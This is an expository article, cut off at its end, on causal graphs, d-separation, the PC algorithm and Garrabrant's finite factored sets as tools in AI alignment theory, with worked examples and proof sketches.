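# Causal graphs, finite factored sets and influence diagrams in AI alignment theory

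## What does a causal graph say, and how is it learned from data?

A causal graph is a diagram of a system in which points stand for variables and arrows for direct causal influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces the idea to the American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s. It singles out two later works as especially influential, one by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and one by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. AI alignment theorists, who study how to get artificial agents to pursue what their designers intend, use causal graphs to ask what an agent's behaviour depends on and what it influences. They also use two newer formalisms that start from the same ideas, finite factored sets and causal influence diagrams. Both are much easier to follow for a reader who knows what a causal graph's arrows imply about data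 and how far data can determine the arrows.

### Variables and arrows

Suppose the world has a finite set of possible states, each with a probability. A variable is a question about the state with a fixed list of answers, such as whether it rained or how many dots the die shows. It divides the states into non-overlapping parts, one for each answer. Pearl accordingly uses "partition" as another word for variable in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of *Causality* (2009).

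The joint distribution of several variables gives a probability to every combination of their values. The conditional probability P(a | b) is the probability of a among the states where b holds, or P(a, b) / P(b). Two variables are independent if P(a | b) = P(a) for all their values, so learning one gives no information about the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if P(a | b, c) = P(a | c) for all values, so learning b gives no further information about a to someone who already knows c.

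This section uses an invented example from *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (Maathuis and Nandy, 2015), a rehabilitation program for prisoners. Of 1,500 released prisoners, 500 had taken part in the program, and 20% of them were rearrested within two years. Among the 1,000 who had not taken part, 50% were rearrested. The proposed causal graph has four variables: the prisoner's motivation (M), participation in the program (T), the social skills the program teaches (S) and rearrest (R). Its arrows are M → T, T → S, S → R and M → R.

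This is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, because following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. M is a parent of T, and S and R are descendants of T. The missing arrows matter too. Because there is no arrow from M to S, motivation can affect social skills only through taking part.

Any joint distribution over the four variables is equal to P(m) · P(t | m) · P(s | m, t) · P(r | m, t, s), simply by the definition of conditional probability. The missing arrows let one cross m out of the third term and t out of the fourth:

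P(m, t, s, r) = P(m) · P(t | m) · P(s | t) · P(r | m, s)

If every variable has two values, specifying an arbitrary joint distribution takes 15 numbers, while specifying this product takes 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9. In general, a distribution factorizes over a DAG if it is the product of each variable's conditional probability given its parents. A DAG together with those conditional probabilities is a Bayesian network. The causal interpretation is not part of this definition and comes from interventions, which are described below.

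### d-separation

Some independences follow from the arrows alone, whatever the conditional probabilities are. d-separation is Pearl's rule for finding them by checking the paths between variables. A path is any unbroken run of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point.

In the chain T → S → R, taking part influences rearrest through social skills. T and R are dependent along this path, but once S is known, T gives no further information about R. Knowing the middle variable blocks the path. This also holds for the fork T ← M → R, where motivation is a common cause of taking part and of rearrest. The dependence along this path disappears among prisoners of equal motivation.

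The collider, M → R ← S, behaves in the opposite way. Two causes of a common effect may be independent, so the path between them is blocked at first, and knowing the effect opens it. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II*, an online tutorial, retells Pearl's example of a lawn that gets wet from rain or from a sprinkler that comes on at random. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, the sprinkler runs on 50% of days independently of the weather, and the grass is wet exactly when at least one of them has happened. Then both happen on 10% of days, rain alone on 10%, the sprinkler alone on 40%, and neither on 40%, so the grass is wet on 60% of days.

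Before anyone looks at the grass, learning whether the sprinkler was on leaves the probability of rain at 0.2. Seeing that the grass is wet raises it to 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. Then learning that the sprinkler was off raises it to 1, since nothing else could have wetted the grass, while learning that the sprinkler was on lowers it to 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The two independent causes have become strongly dependent, even though neither influences the other. Seeing a symptom of the common effect, such as muddy footprints in the hall, also makes them dependent, but more weakly.

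*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) states the full rule in terms of blocked paths. A set of variables Z blocks a path between two variables outside Z if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider where neither the middle variable nor any of its descendants is in Z. Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them.

In the prison graph, two paths connect M and S. T blocks M → T → S, and the collider at R blocks M → R ← S as long as R is not in Z. So T d-separates M from S, but T and R together do not. M and S together d-separate T from R, but neither does so alone.

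d-separation is both sound and complete, a result that Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) take as their starting point in *Factored Space Models*. Soundness means that if Z d-separates X from Y in a graph, then X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that factorizes over that graph. Completeness means that if Z does not d-separate them, then in at least one such distribution they are dependent given Z. No cleverer rule could extract further independences from the graph alone.

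Meek (1995), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, proved that for any DAG over variables with finitely many values, at least one distribution has all the independences d-separation implies and no others. The older, weaker completeness result allowed a different distribution for each independence that d-separation does not imply, which would be little help for recovering a graph from one distribution.

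A distribution satisfies the Markov condition for a graph if every d-separation in the graph is an independence in the distribution. Soundness guarantees this for any distribution that factorizes over the graph. A distribution is faithful to the graph if, conversely, every independence in the distribution is a d-separation in the graph. If both conditions hold, the graph is a perfect map of the distribution. Factorization does not guarantee faithfulness, which is an additional and more contentious assumption.

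### Seeing and doing

A structural causal model replaces the conditional probabilities with equations. Each variable is a function of its parents and of a noise variable of its own:

M = f(N_M), T = g(M, N_T), S = h(T, N_S), R = k(M, S, N_R)

The noise variables represent everything left out of the model. They are mutually independent, which amounts to assuming that no unmeasured factor influences two of the modeled variables. The noise is the only source of randomness, so its values determine all the other variables. Under these assumptions, the model's distribution factorizes over the graph.

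Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the other equations alone. Pearl writes do(T = 1) for an intervention that sets T to 1. On the graph, this deletes the arrows into T. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the flame of a gas grill depends on the gas level and the igniter. If somebody overrides the mechanism and sets the flame to low, the meat comes out rare but the gas knob stays where it was, because the effects of an intervention only follow the direction of the arrows.

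Seeing that someone took part is therefore different from making them take part. Maathuis and Nandy point out that volunteers may be more motivated to begin with, in which case the 20% rate among them is a poor guide to a compulsory program. One can fill in their table so that the program is worthless. Suppose the rearrest rate is 10% for motivated prisoners and 60% for unmotivated ones, whether or not they take part:

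| | Took part | Rearrests | Did not take part | Rearrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated | 400 | 40 | 200 | 20 |
| Unmotivated | 100 | 60 | 800 | 480 |
| All | 500 | 100 (20%) | 1,000 | 500 (50%) |

The bottom row is the original data, and the 30-point gap in it is due entirely to motivation. Leaving social skills aside, the two quantities are:

P(R = 1 | T = 1) = Σ_m P(m | T = 1) · P(R = 1 | m, T = 1) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20

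P(R = 1 | do(T = 1)) = Σ_m P(m) · P(R = 1 | m, T = 1) = 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40

The only difference is the weight on motivation. Among participants, 80% are motivated, but a compulsory program would take in all prisoners, and only 40% of them are motivated. Deleting the arrow from M to T removes the factor P(t | m) from the product and leaves the other factors unchanged. The same sum for do(T = 0) also gives 0.40, so the program has no effect.

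Structural causal models, unlike Bayesian networks, can be used to answer counterfactual questions. For example, one can hold a particular prisoner's noise values fixed, change the equation for T, and compute whether that prisoner would have avoided rearrest. Conditional probabilities alone do not determine the answer.

### Which way the arrow points

All of this assumes that the graph is known. Recovering it from data is harder, and fails even with two variables. As Verma and Pearl (1990) point out in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, P(a) P(b | a) = P(a, b) = P(b) P(a | b), so any joint distribution that fits the graph a → b fits b → a equally well.

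The prison table shows how little the numbers help. Read forwards, a third of prisoners take part and 20% of those go on to rearrest, so the two coincide for one prisoner in fifteen. Read backwards, 40% of prisoners have a rearrest and one sixth of those took part, which is again one in fifteen. The data fit an arrow from rearrest to participation perfectly, and only the calendar rules it out. A hidden common cause with no arrow between the two would fit as well. (Extra assumptions about the form of the equations can break the tie. Maathuis and Nandy describe a method that identifies direction in linear models if the noise does not follow a normal distribution. Independence by itself cannot.)

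With a third variable, the direction of the arrows can sometimes be inferred from data. There are four ways to orient the path a – b – c. The two chains and the fork, a → b → c, a ← b ← c and a ← b → c, all imply that a and c are independent given b, and imply no other independence. The collider, a → b ← c, implies that a and c are unconditionally independent but allows them to be dependent given b. If a and c are independent in the data but dependent given b, and we assume faithfulness and no hidden common causes, we can conclude that b is an effect of both. This also gives some information about order in time, even when the data contain no timestamps.

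Verma and Pearl showed that two DAGs imply the same independences if and only if they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two parents have no edge between them. Graphs that match in this way form a Markov equivalence class, and independences alone cannot distinguish between graphs in the same class.

### The PC algorithm

The best-known procedure for finding the class is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour according to *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016). Colombo and Maathuis describe it in three steps in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (2012).

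1. Find the edges. Begin with an edge between every pair of variables, and delete it wherever the pair is independent outright. Test each surviving pair again given one other variable, then given two, and so on, drawing the conditioning variables only from the current neighbours of one member of the pair. Whenever a test finds independence, delete the edge and record the conditioning set.
2. Find the colliders. Take every triple X – Z – Y in which X and Y have no edge between them. If Z is absent from the set recorded for X and Y, orient the triple as X → Z ← Y.
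3. Orient whatever else is forced. If one direction for a remaining edge would create a new collider or a cycle, choose the other.

The algorithm is practical because step 1 conditions only on subsets of neighbours. This is enough because, if any set d-separates two variables in a DAG, the parents of one of them do. Nobody knows the parents in advance, but they are always among the current neighbours, because the algorithm deletes only edges that are not in the true graph. Conditioning on every subset of the other variables would take about 50 million tests for 20 variables (190 pairs, with 262,144 subsets for each). Maathuis and Nandy report that the algorithm can handle thousands of variables if the graph is sparse. *Reusable Conditional Resampling via Flow Matching for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that the search in step 1 is still typically the computational bottleneck.

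Step 2 works because any set that separates X from Y must contain Z if Z is the middle of a chain or fork, and cannot contain Z if Z is a collider. In a chain or fork, the path X – Z – Y stays open unless Z is in the conditioning set. If Z is a collider, conditioning on it opens the path.

The lawn example can be extended by adding footprints (F) as an effect of wet grass (W) and making the wetting a little unreliable, so that dew sometimes wets the grass and sun sometimes dries it. Rain and the sprinkler are independent without conditioning on anything, so the algorithm removes the edge between them and records the empty set. Given W, footprints are independent of rain and of the sprinkler, so it removes those two edges and records {W} for each pair. The remaining three edges connect W to rain, the sprinkler and footprints. W is not in the set recorded for rain and the sprinkler, so it is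 a collider between them, and both of their edges point into W. W is in the set recorded for rain and footprints, so it is not a collider between those two. Since the arrow from rain already points into W, the last edge must be W → F, and the algorithm has recovered every arrow.

The data reveal less of the prison graph, even if all four arrows are real and the distribution is faithful. No two variables are independent unconditionally, but M and S are independent given T, and T and R are independent given M and S. Because R is not in the set that separates M and S, we can infer M → R ← S. The other two edges can run M → T → S, M ← T → S or M ← T ← S, and the data fit all three equally well. Which one is right matters a great deal for policy. If motivation leads to participation, we have to correct for motivation, as above. If participation produces both motivation and social skills, the raw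 gap of 30 points is the true effect of the program. If social skills lead to participation, they are a common cause of participation and rearrest, and we have to correct for them instead. Maathuis and Nandy describe a method that computes the effect under each graph that fits the data and reports the spread.

Spirtes and his co-authors proved that the algorithm returns exactly the equivalence class of the true graph if the distribution is faithful, there are no unmeasured common causes, and we know exactly which independences hold. In practice, the algorithm has to rely on statistical tests to judge independence, and wrongly deleting one edge changes which tests come later. Colombo and Maathuis ran the algorithm on the activity of 5,361 yeast genes measured in only 63 organisms, and shuffled the order of the genes 25 times. Each run found roughly 5,000 edges. About 1,500 edges appeared under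 every ordering, while about 2,000 appeared under at most half of them. A modified version removes this dependence on order, but 63 samples are still very few for a graph of that size.

### When faithfulness fails

Suppose two fair coins are tossed and a bell rings if they match. Any two of these three variables determine the third, but knowing the result of either coin alone leaves the chance of a ring at one half. Because every pair of variables is independent, the PC algorithm deletes every edge in its first round and outputs an empty graph.

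Unfaithful cases have probability zero if the probabilities are drawn at random from a smooth distribution. If the second coin lands heads with probability q, the chance of a ring is q after heads on the first coin and 1 − q after tails, so the bell is independent of the first coin only if 2q − 1 = 0. Meek's proof generalises this by showing that every independence the graph does not imply requires the probabilities to satisfy a polynomial equation, whose solutions form a set of measure zero.

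That result covers variables with finitely many values, and Spirtes and his co-authors had the same result for linear models with normally distributed noise. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) has since shown that the faithful distributions for any DAG form a dense, open set, with no restriction on the kind of distribution. This means that every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and that a small enough change to a faithful distribution never makes it unfaithful.

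This is only partly reassuring. Meek thought the practical problem was near violations. With q = 0.51 the distribution is faithful, but it takes roughly 10,000 tosses before the dependence is twice its standard error, and at ordinary sample sizes the algorithm makes the same mistake as before. Also, not all systems come from random draws, and Boeken and colleagues give the example of a thermostat. Opening a window lets in cold air, the thermostat turns up the heating, and the two effects on room temperature cancel. The window influences the temperature along two paths, but window and temperature are independent in the data. An engineer chose the thermostat's settings to get that cancellation, so it doesn't matter that random settings would produce it with probability zero. The same should hold for anything good at keeping a quantity steady.

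Determinism is the other exception, and it matters for the comparison with factored sets. In the original lawn example, the grass is wet exactly when it rained or the sprinkler ran, so rain and sprinkler together determine wet grass (W). Given both, W cannot vary, so it is independent of the footprints. The PC algorithm tests for this independence because rain and sprinkler are both neighbours of W, and it then deletes the edge between W and the footprints. The footprints end up connected to nothing. Including both a variable and a function of it, such as a total and its parts, can cause the same kind of failure.

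### Why students of agents wanted this language

Many questions about an agent are about interventions. Everitt and colleagues ask, for instance, whether a system that recommends posts has an incentive to change its users' opinions so that their clicks become easier to predict. We can't tell from a correlation between posts and opinions, for the same reason that we can't tell from the prison table whether the program works. Causal influence diagrams therefore keep Pearl's arrows and mark some nodes as decisions and others as utilities. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) wanted to infer time from data, as Pearl does, but without taking the list of variables as given, so he replaced the graph with a set written as a product of partitions.

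## What is a finite factored set?

A finite factored set is a finite set of possible outcomes together with a list of variables, called factors, such that every combination of their values corresponds to exactly one outcome. It plays the role that the causal graph plays in Pearl's theory. A list of variables supplied in advance can be wrong, as when a doctor misidentifies a symptom, so Garrabrant starts from the set of outcomes and treats every partition of it as a variable.

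Two coin tosses have four possible outcomes, which can be partitioned in 15 ways, and many of these partitions are functions of one another. In the lawn example, a single variable of this kind made the PC algorithm delete a real edge. A theory that counts every partition as a variable therefore needs another way to tell which variables are independent.

### Partitions

The two coins and the bell that rings if they match will serve again. The outcomes are HH, HT, TH and TT. The bell adds no outcomes of its own, because the coins determine it. The three variables are these partitions:

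- First (how the first coin landed): {HH, HT} and {TH, TT}
- Second (how the second coin landed): {HH, TH} and {HT, TT}
- Match (whether the bell rings): {HH, TT} and {HT, TH}

If we write heads as 0 and tails as 1, Match is the XOR of the two bits, which is 0 when they are equal and 1 when they differ.

One partition is finer than another if knowing its value determines the value of the other. The common refinement of two partitions puts two outcomes in the same part exactly when both partitions do, so knowing its value is the same as knowing both of theirs. The common refinement of First and Second separates all four outcomes. So does the common refinement of First and Match, because the first coin and the bell together determine the second coin.

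### Factorizations

A factorization of a set is a collection of partitions, each with at least two parts, such that any parts chosen one from each partition share exactly one element. For example, the faces of a die can be factored into "odd or even" and "which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6", because each pair has one odd and one even number. "Odd or even" and "at most 3 or above 3" do not form a factorization, because the parts "odd" and "at most 3" share two elements, 1 and 3.

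The four outcomes of the coin tosses have exactly four factorizations:

- a single factor with the four parts {HH}, {HT}, {TH} and {TT}
- First and Second
- First and Match
- Second and Match

All three variables together do not form a factorization, because no outcome has two heads and a silent bell. Each factorization fits a different story about how the outcome was produced. If First and Second are the factors, two people toss coins and the bell rings if the coins match. If First and Match are the factors, one person tosses a coin, a hidden mechanism determines whether the bell will ring, and someone then places the second coin so that it matches the first only if the bell will ring.

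Garrabrant points out a symmetry between factorizations and partitions. A partition presents a set as a sum, in which the sizes of the parts add up to the size of the set. A factorization presents it as a product, in which the numbers of parts in the factors multiply to the size of the set. A set with a prime number of elements therefore has only one factorization, which has a single factor.

Sets of other sizes have many factorizations. Six elements can be arranged in a grid of two rows and three columns in 720 ways. The 12 ways of reordering the rows and columns leave the factorization the same, so there are 720 / 12 = 60 factorizations of this shape, or 61 in total with the single-factor one. A set of eight elements has 1,681 (840 of the form 2 × 4, 840 of the form 2 × 2 × 2, and the single-factor one), and a set of twelve has 13,638,241. Garrabrant was surprised to find the sequence of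 these counts missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and added it in April 2021. The set of outcomes alone gives no reason to prefer any of these factorizations, so choosing one is a substantive claim about the world.

### Mixing outcomes with the chimera function

Since every combination of factor values belongs to exactly one outcome, we can build an outcome by taking some factor values from one outcome and the rest from another. For outcomes s and t and a set C of factors, χ_C(s, t) is the outcome that agrees with s on the factors in C and with t on all the other factors. Garrabrant's name for χ is the chimera function, because it fuses properties of different elements. (In its general form it can take each factor from a different outcome, but the definitions below need only two.)

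For the die, taking the parity from 1 and the pair from 6 gives 5. For the coins, the result depends on the factorization. If the factors are First and Second, taking First from HH and the rest from TT gives HT. If the factors are First and Match, the same operation gives HH, because TT now supplies the value of Match, which is that the bell rings.

### History, orthogonality and before

A set C of factors generates a variable X if changing the factors outside C never changes the value of X. In terms of mixing, X must have the same value at χ_C(s, t) as at s, for all s and t. The history of X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors that generates X, which means the smallest set whose values are enough to compute X.

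Suppose First and Second are the factors. First alone does not generate Match, because taking the first flip from HH and the second from TT gives HT, and the bell rings for HH but not for HT. Second alone fails in the same way, so h(Match) = {First, Second}.

It is not obvious that a smallest set exists, since two different sets might both generate X without either containing the other. If C and D both generate X, however, then so do the factors they have in common. To take only those common factors from s and the rest from t, mix twice:

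χ_{C∩D}(s, t) = χ_C(χ_D(s, t), t)

The inner mixture has the same value of X as s, because D generates X. The outer mixture has the same value of X as the inner one, because C generates X. Intersecting all the generating sets in this way gives a generating set contained in all the others.

The histories of the three variables under each factorization are as follows, with D for the single factor that has four parts:

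| Factors | h(First) | h(Second) | h(Match) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, Second | {First} | {Second} | {First, Second} |
| First, Match | {First} | {First, Match} | {Match} |
| Second, Match | {Second, Match} | {Second} | {Match} |
| D | {D} | {D} | {D} |

Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. X is before Y if every factor in h(X) is also in h(Y), and strictly before Y if h(Y) also has at least one other factor. In the top row, the two coins are orthogonal and both are strictly before Match. In the next row, First and Match are orthogonal and both are strictly before the second coin, as in the story where somebody places that coin to fit the other two variables. In the bottom row, no two variables are orthogonal, and each is before the others, but not strictly.

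This notion of time doesn't depend on clock time, so two unrelated coin tosses have no order even if they are an hour apart. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the factors as sources of randomness. If the factors take their values one after another, in any order, and X is before Y, then X never gets its value later than Y does. Counterintuitively, a function of a variable is always before that variable. With parity and pair as factors, for example, whether the die shows an even number is strictly before which number it shows.

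Orthogonality alone can define "before", since X is before Y exactly when every variable orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. If h(X) is a subset of h(Y), any history disjoint from h(Y) is also disjoint from h(X). If h(X) is not a subset of h(Y), some factor is in h(X) but not in h(Y), and that factor, taken as a variable, is orthogonal to Y but not to X. Garrabrant thinks this characterization of time is natural even outside his formalism. It could also let the method infer time from data, because the theorem below relates orthogonality to statistical independence.

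### Conditioning on an event

Learning that an event E has happened removes every outcome outside E. But it is not enough to define the history of X given E as the smallest set of factors that determines X within E. That definition fails in Garrabrant and colleagues' example of two coins known to have landed alike.

Let First and Second be the factors, and let E be {HH, TT}. Within E, First determines First and Second determines Second, so their histories would be {First} and {Second}. These share no factors, so the two coins would count as orthogonal given E, even though each coin's result determines the other's. The definition would also fail to give a unique history. Second also determines First within E, so {First} and {Second} would both be minimal sets for First, and their intersection is the empty set, which does not determine First.

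Garrabrant therefore adds a further condition. For C to generate X given E, the factors in C must determine X within E, and mixing two outcomes from E must also give an outcome in E, meaning that χ_C(s, t) is in E for all s and t in E. Taking the first coin from HH and the second from TT gives HT, which is outside E, so {First} fails, and so does {Second}. The empty set and {First, Second} both satisfy the mixing condition, but only {First, Second} determines how the first coin landed. The history of each coin given E is therefore {First, Second}, so the coins are no longer orthogonal.

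We can picture the mixing condition by arranging the outcomes on a grid, with the factors in C along one side and the remaining factors along the other. The condition holds if E is a rectangle, meaning some set of rows crossed with some set of columns. If the factors start out independent and we condition on a rectangle, the factors on one side remain independent of those on the other. The event {HH, TT} is a diagonal, and conditioning on a diagonal makes the factors dependent.

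Conditioning can leave a variable's history unchanged, enlarge it or empty it. A third coin, tossed alongside the other two, keeps its own history when we learn that the first two landed alike. In the original lawn example, where rain and the sprinkler are the factors, the grass is wet in three of the four outcomes. Combining the rain value from "no rain, sprinkler on" with the sprinkler value from "rain, sprinkler off" gives "no rain, sprinkler off", where the grass is dry. Given wet grass, rain and the sprinkler therefore each have both factors in their history. Given dry grass, only one outcome remains, so no variable can vary and every history is empty.

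X and Y are orthogonal given a variable Z if their histories are disjoint given each value of Z. Rain and the sprinkler are orthogonal when we condition on nothing, but not given the state of the grass, because their histories are disjoint given dry grass but overlap given wet grass. The grass therefore behaves like a collider in a causal graph, although the definition of orthogonality doesn't use arrows or paths.

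Finite factored sets can handle variables that determine each other. If Z determines X, then X has only one possible value once we know Z, so its history given Z is empty and X is orthogonal to everything given Z, even itself. Conversely, X is orthogonal to itself given Z only if Z determines X.

### The fundamental theorem

So far there have been no probabilities. A probability distribution on a factored set is one that makes the factors independent, so that the probability of an outcome is the product of the probabilities of its factor values. What Garrabrant calls the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets is the following equivalence. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if, for every distribution that makes the factors independent and for all values x, y and z,

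P(x, z) · P(y, z) = P(x, y, z) · P(z)

Whenever P(z) is positive, this is the usual definition of conditional independence. Writing it with products avoids dividing by zero.

The word "every" matters because independence under one distribution is not enough for orthogonality. With First and Second as factors, the first coin and the bell are independent if the second coin is fair, but any bias in the second coin makes them dependent, so they are not orthogonal. Garrabrant and colleagues call orthogonality structural independence because it identifies the independences that come from the structure of the process rather than from particular probabilities.

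They also prove a stronger version, that if X and Y are independent given Z throughout some open region of the distributions on a factored set, however small, then X and Y are orthogonal given Z. Accidental independences, like that of the fair coin and the bell, therefore never hold throughout an open region, so an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can destroy them. Meek proved a similar result for causal graphs, that unfaithful distributions have measure zero.

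One direction of the theorem is easy. If the histories are disjoint and the mixing condition holds, X and Y depend on separate groups of factors, and conditioning does not make those groups dependent. Surprisingly, the converse also holds, so X and Y are independent across all these distributions only if their histories are disjoint.

### The proof through polynomials

Garrabrant's proof turns events into polynomials. Give each value of each factor a symbol, say a and a′ for heads and tails on the first coin, and c and c′ for heads and tails on the second. Each outcome becomes a product of symbols (HT is ac′), and the characteristic polynomial Q of an event is the sum over its outcomes:

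Q(any outcome) = ac + ac′ + a′c + a′c′ = (a + a′)(c + c′)

Q(first coin heads) = ac + ac′ = a(c + c′)

Q(match) = ac + a′c′

If we replace the symbols by the probabilities of the factor values, the polynomial of an event becomes its probability.

The polynomial for "any outcome" splits into a part for each coin, whereas ac + a′c′ does not split at all. In general, an event's polynomial Q splits exactly where the event is a rectangle. Suppose Q is a product of two smaller polynomials. All the symbols for one coin must then be in the same polynomial, because otherwise multiplying out would give a term with two symbols for that coin, and no outcome has such a term. The irreducible pieces of Q, those that do not split further, therefore correspond to the smallest groups of factors that we can mix without leaving the event.

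This gives an algebraic test for orthogonality. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if, for all values,

Q(x, z) · Q(y, z) = Q(x, y, z) · Q(z)

For the two coins, with nothing to condition on and heads for both, each side equals ac(a + a′)(c + c′). For the first coin and the bell, the left side is a(c + c′)(ac + a′c′) and the right side is ac(a + a′)(c + c′). The right side minus the left is

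aa′(c + c′)(c − c′)

This is not the zero polynomial, so the two variables are not orthogonal. It equals zero when c = c′, that is, when the second coin is fair, which is where the accidental independence occurs.

To see why orthogonality implies the equation, let C be the history of X given z. The event z is a rectangle, with the factors in C along one side and the remaining factors along the other. X depends only on the factors in C, and Y only on the remaining factors. Each of the four polynomials is therefore a product of one piece for C and one for the rest, and both sides of the equation are products of the same four pieces.

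For the converse, suppose the equation holds but some factor f is in both histories given z. Then f belongs to one of the smallest groups that we can mix within z, and that group has an irreducible polynomial p, which divides Q(z). By the equation, p also divides Q(x, z) · Q(y, z) for every x and y. An irreducible polynomial that divides a product must divide one of the terms. So p divides Q(x, z) for every x or Q(y, z) for every y, since otherwise we could pick an x and a y for which it divides neither. Say p divides Q(x, z) for every x. Then learning the value of X adds no restriction on the factors in the group, so they do not help determine X, which contradicts f being in the history of X given z.

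We still need to get from probabilities to polynomials. Suppose X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution on the factored set. We can rescale any positive values of the symbols to get such a distribution. Rescaling multiplies both sides of the equation by the same amount, so the equation also holds for the original values. The difference between the two sides is therefore zero for all positive inputs, which means it is the zero polynomial.

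### Infinite sets

The definitions and the proof both rely on finiteness. Garrabrant wanted to extend the theory to infinite cases, partly because infinitely many factors might allow it to describe continuous time. The theory's notion of "before" is somewhat promising for this because it behaves like ancestry in a graph and doesn't require a notion of an immediate parent.

If there are finitely many factors but some have infinitely many values, histories still exist. However, the polynomials become infinite sums, and the proof does not carry over directly. Garrabrant conjectured that the theorem still holds in this case.

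With infinitely many factors, a variable may have no history. If we toss infinitely many coins and X is whether the number of heads is finite, then no single coin affects X, so removing any coin from a generating set leaves another generating set. There is therefore no smallest generating set, and the intersection of all of them is empty. If we took that intersection as the history, X would be orthogonal to itself despite having two possible values. Garrabrant suspects that this may be desirable. By Kolmogorov's zero–one law, an event that is determined by infinitely many independent coins but unaffected by changing finitely many of them has probability 0 or 1, so it is independent of itself.

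He considered two other definitions. One calls X and Y orthogonal if two disjoint sets of factors generate them. The other first merges the factors into finitely many groups and then applies the finite-dimensional definition. He preferred the second because he conjectured that only it would preserve the basic rules orthogonality obeys in the finite case.

Garrabrant did not expect the fundamental theorem to hold with infinitely many factors. Suppose the factors are an infinite sequence of coin flips. Let X be whether all the coins land tails, and Y whether they all land heads. Both depend on every coin, so a sensible definition should not make them orthogonal. But if the coins are independent, all heads can have positive probability only if the chance of tails approaches zero along the sequence, and all tails only if the chance of heads does. These conditions cannot both hold, so at least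 one of the two events has probability zero, and an event with probability zero is independent of everything. X and Y would therefore be independent in every distribution with independent coins without being orthogonal, which the theorem rules out.

In *A Theory of Structural Independence*, Mayer (2024) proves a version of the theorem for any finite or infinite number of factors. He fixes a reference distribution that makes the factors independent, and considers only distributions that also make them independent and give probability zero to the same events. Histories are defined only up to events of probability zero. The mixing condition now requires the factors in the history to be independent of the remaining factors given Z, and checking this in the reference distribution is enough.

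The polynomial proof no longer works in this setting, and Mayer replaces it with an argument about which factors matter. Suppose two events A and B are independent in every admissible distribution. Take two of these, P and Q, that differ only in the probabilities of a single factor. Their average R also makes the factors independent, so A and B are independent under R as well. Writing out the three independences and cancelling gives

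(P(A) − Q(A)) · (P(B) − Q(B)) = 0

Changing one factor can therefore shift the probability of A or of B, but not both. The same calculation works when conditioning on Z. Mayer shows that each factor is irrelevant to at least one of the two events under all admissible changes, and that an event's history consists of exactly the factors relevant to it. Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar proof by Mayer for the finite theorem.

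Garrabrant's example does not contradict Mayer's theorem, because Mayer's definition ignores events of probability zero. Under any reference distribution with independent coins, all heads or all tails has probability zero, so the definition treats the corresponding variable as constant and its history is empty. The two variables are therefore orthogonal, which is the conclusion Garrabrant wanted to avoid.

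The reference distribution also restricts which distributions are admissible when there are infinitely many factors. If the reference is an infinite sequence of fair coins, a sequence of coins that each land heads with probability 51% is not admissible. Its long-run share of heads is 51% with probability one, but that event has probability zero under the fair coins. A sequence of biased coins is admissible only if the biases shrink toward zero quickly enough.

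The restriction matters less for Garrabrant's conjecture about finitely many factors. We can choose a reference distribution that gives every outcome positive probability if each factor has countably many values, but not if a factor ranges over a continuum. In the countable case, Mayer's theorem covers all the distributions in the conjecture.

Even there, the conjecture as Garrabrant worded it seems to follow from the finite theorem by a short argument. Suppose some factor f is in the histories of both X and Y given a value of Z. Then every set of factors that omits f fails to generate X and fails to generate Y, and one pair of outcomes is enough to show each failure. Since there are only finitely many sets of factors, finitely many outcomes show all the failures. Restricting each factor to the values that occur in those outcomes gives a finite factored set in which f is still in both histories,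 so some distribution on it makes X and Y dependent given Z. That distribution is also a distribution on the original set, with probability zero on all other outcomes. The proof of the other direction, from disjoint histories to independence, does not use polynomials.

This argument takes the theorem's equation literally, and the equation is trivially true for any z with probability zero. If Z is continuous, every z can have probability zero. Mayer's theorem is about the stronger notion of conditional independence that statisticians use for continuous variables.

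## How does a factored set infer which variable came first?

Suppose a sender transmits a single bit down a line that sometimes flips it. Let X be the bit sent and Y the bit received, and let V be 1 if the line flips the bit and 0 if it does not, so that Y is the XOR of X and V. The sender transmits 0 with probability 0.7. The line leaves a bit alone with probability 0.8, whichever bit it is. The combinations of X and Y then have these probabilities:

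| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| X = 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1 |

Suppose an engineer has this table without the labels "sent" and "received", and wants to know which bit came first. The PC algorithm's output depends on which variables she supplies. It returns an undirected edge for X and Y, which are dependent, and no edge for X and V, which are independent. Both pairs describe the same four outcomes with the same probabilities, since any two of the three bits determine the third.

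Pearl's method infers order from both the statistics and a choice of variables. Garrabrant therefore starts from the outcomes alone and treats X, Y and V as three of the 15 variables that can be defined on those outcomes.

In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an interview with Daniel Filan, Garrabrant gave another motive for factored sets, which comes from modelling agents. A chess player chooses a move by consulting a rough forecast of what will follow, and the forecast is something like a less detailed copy of the events. If a graph includes both the forecast and the events as nodes, one is nearly a function of the other, and Pearl's methods are much worse at inferring order among such variables.

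### Models that fit the data

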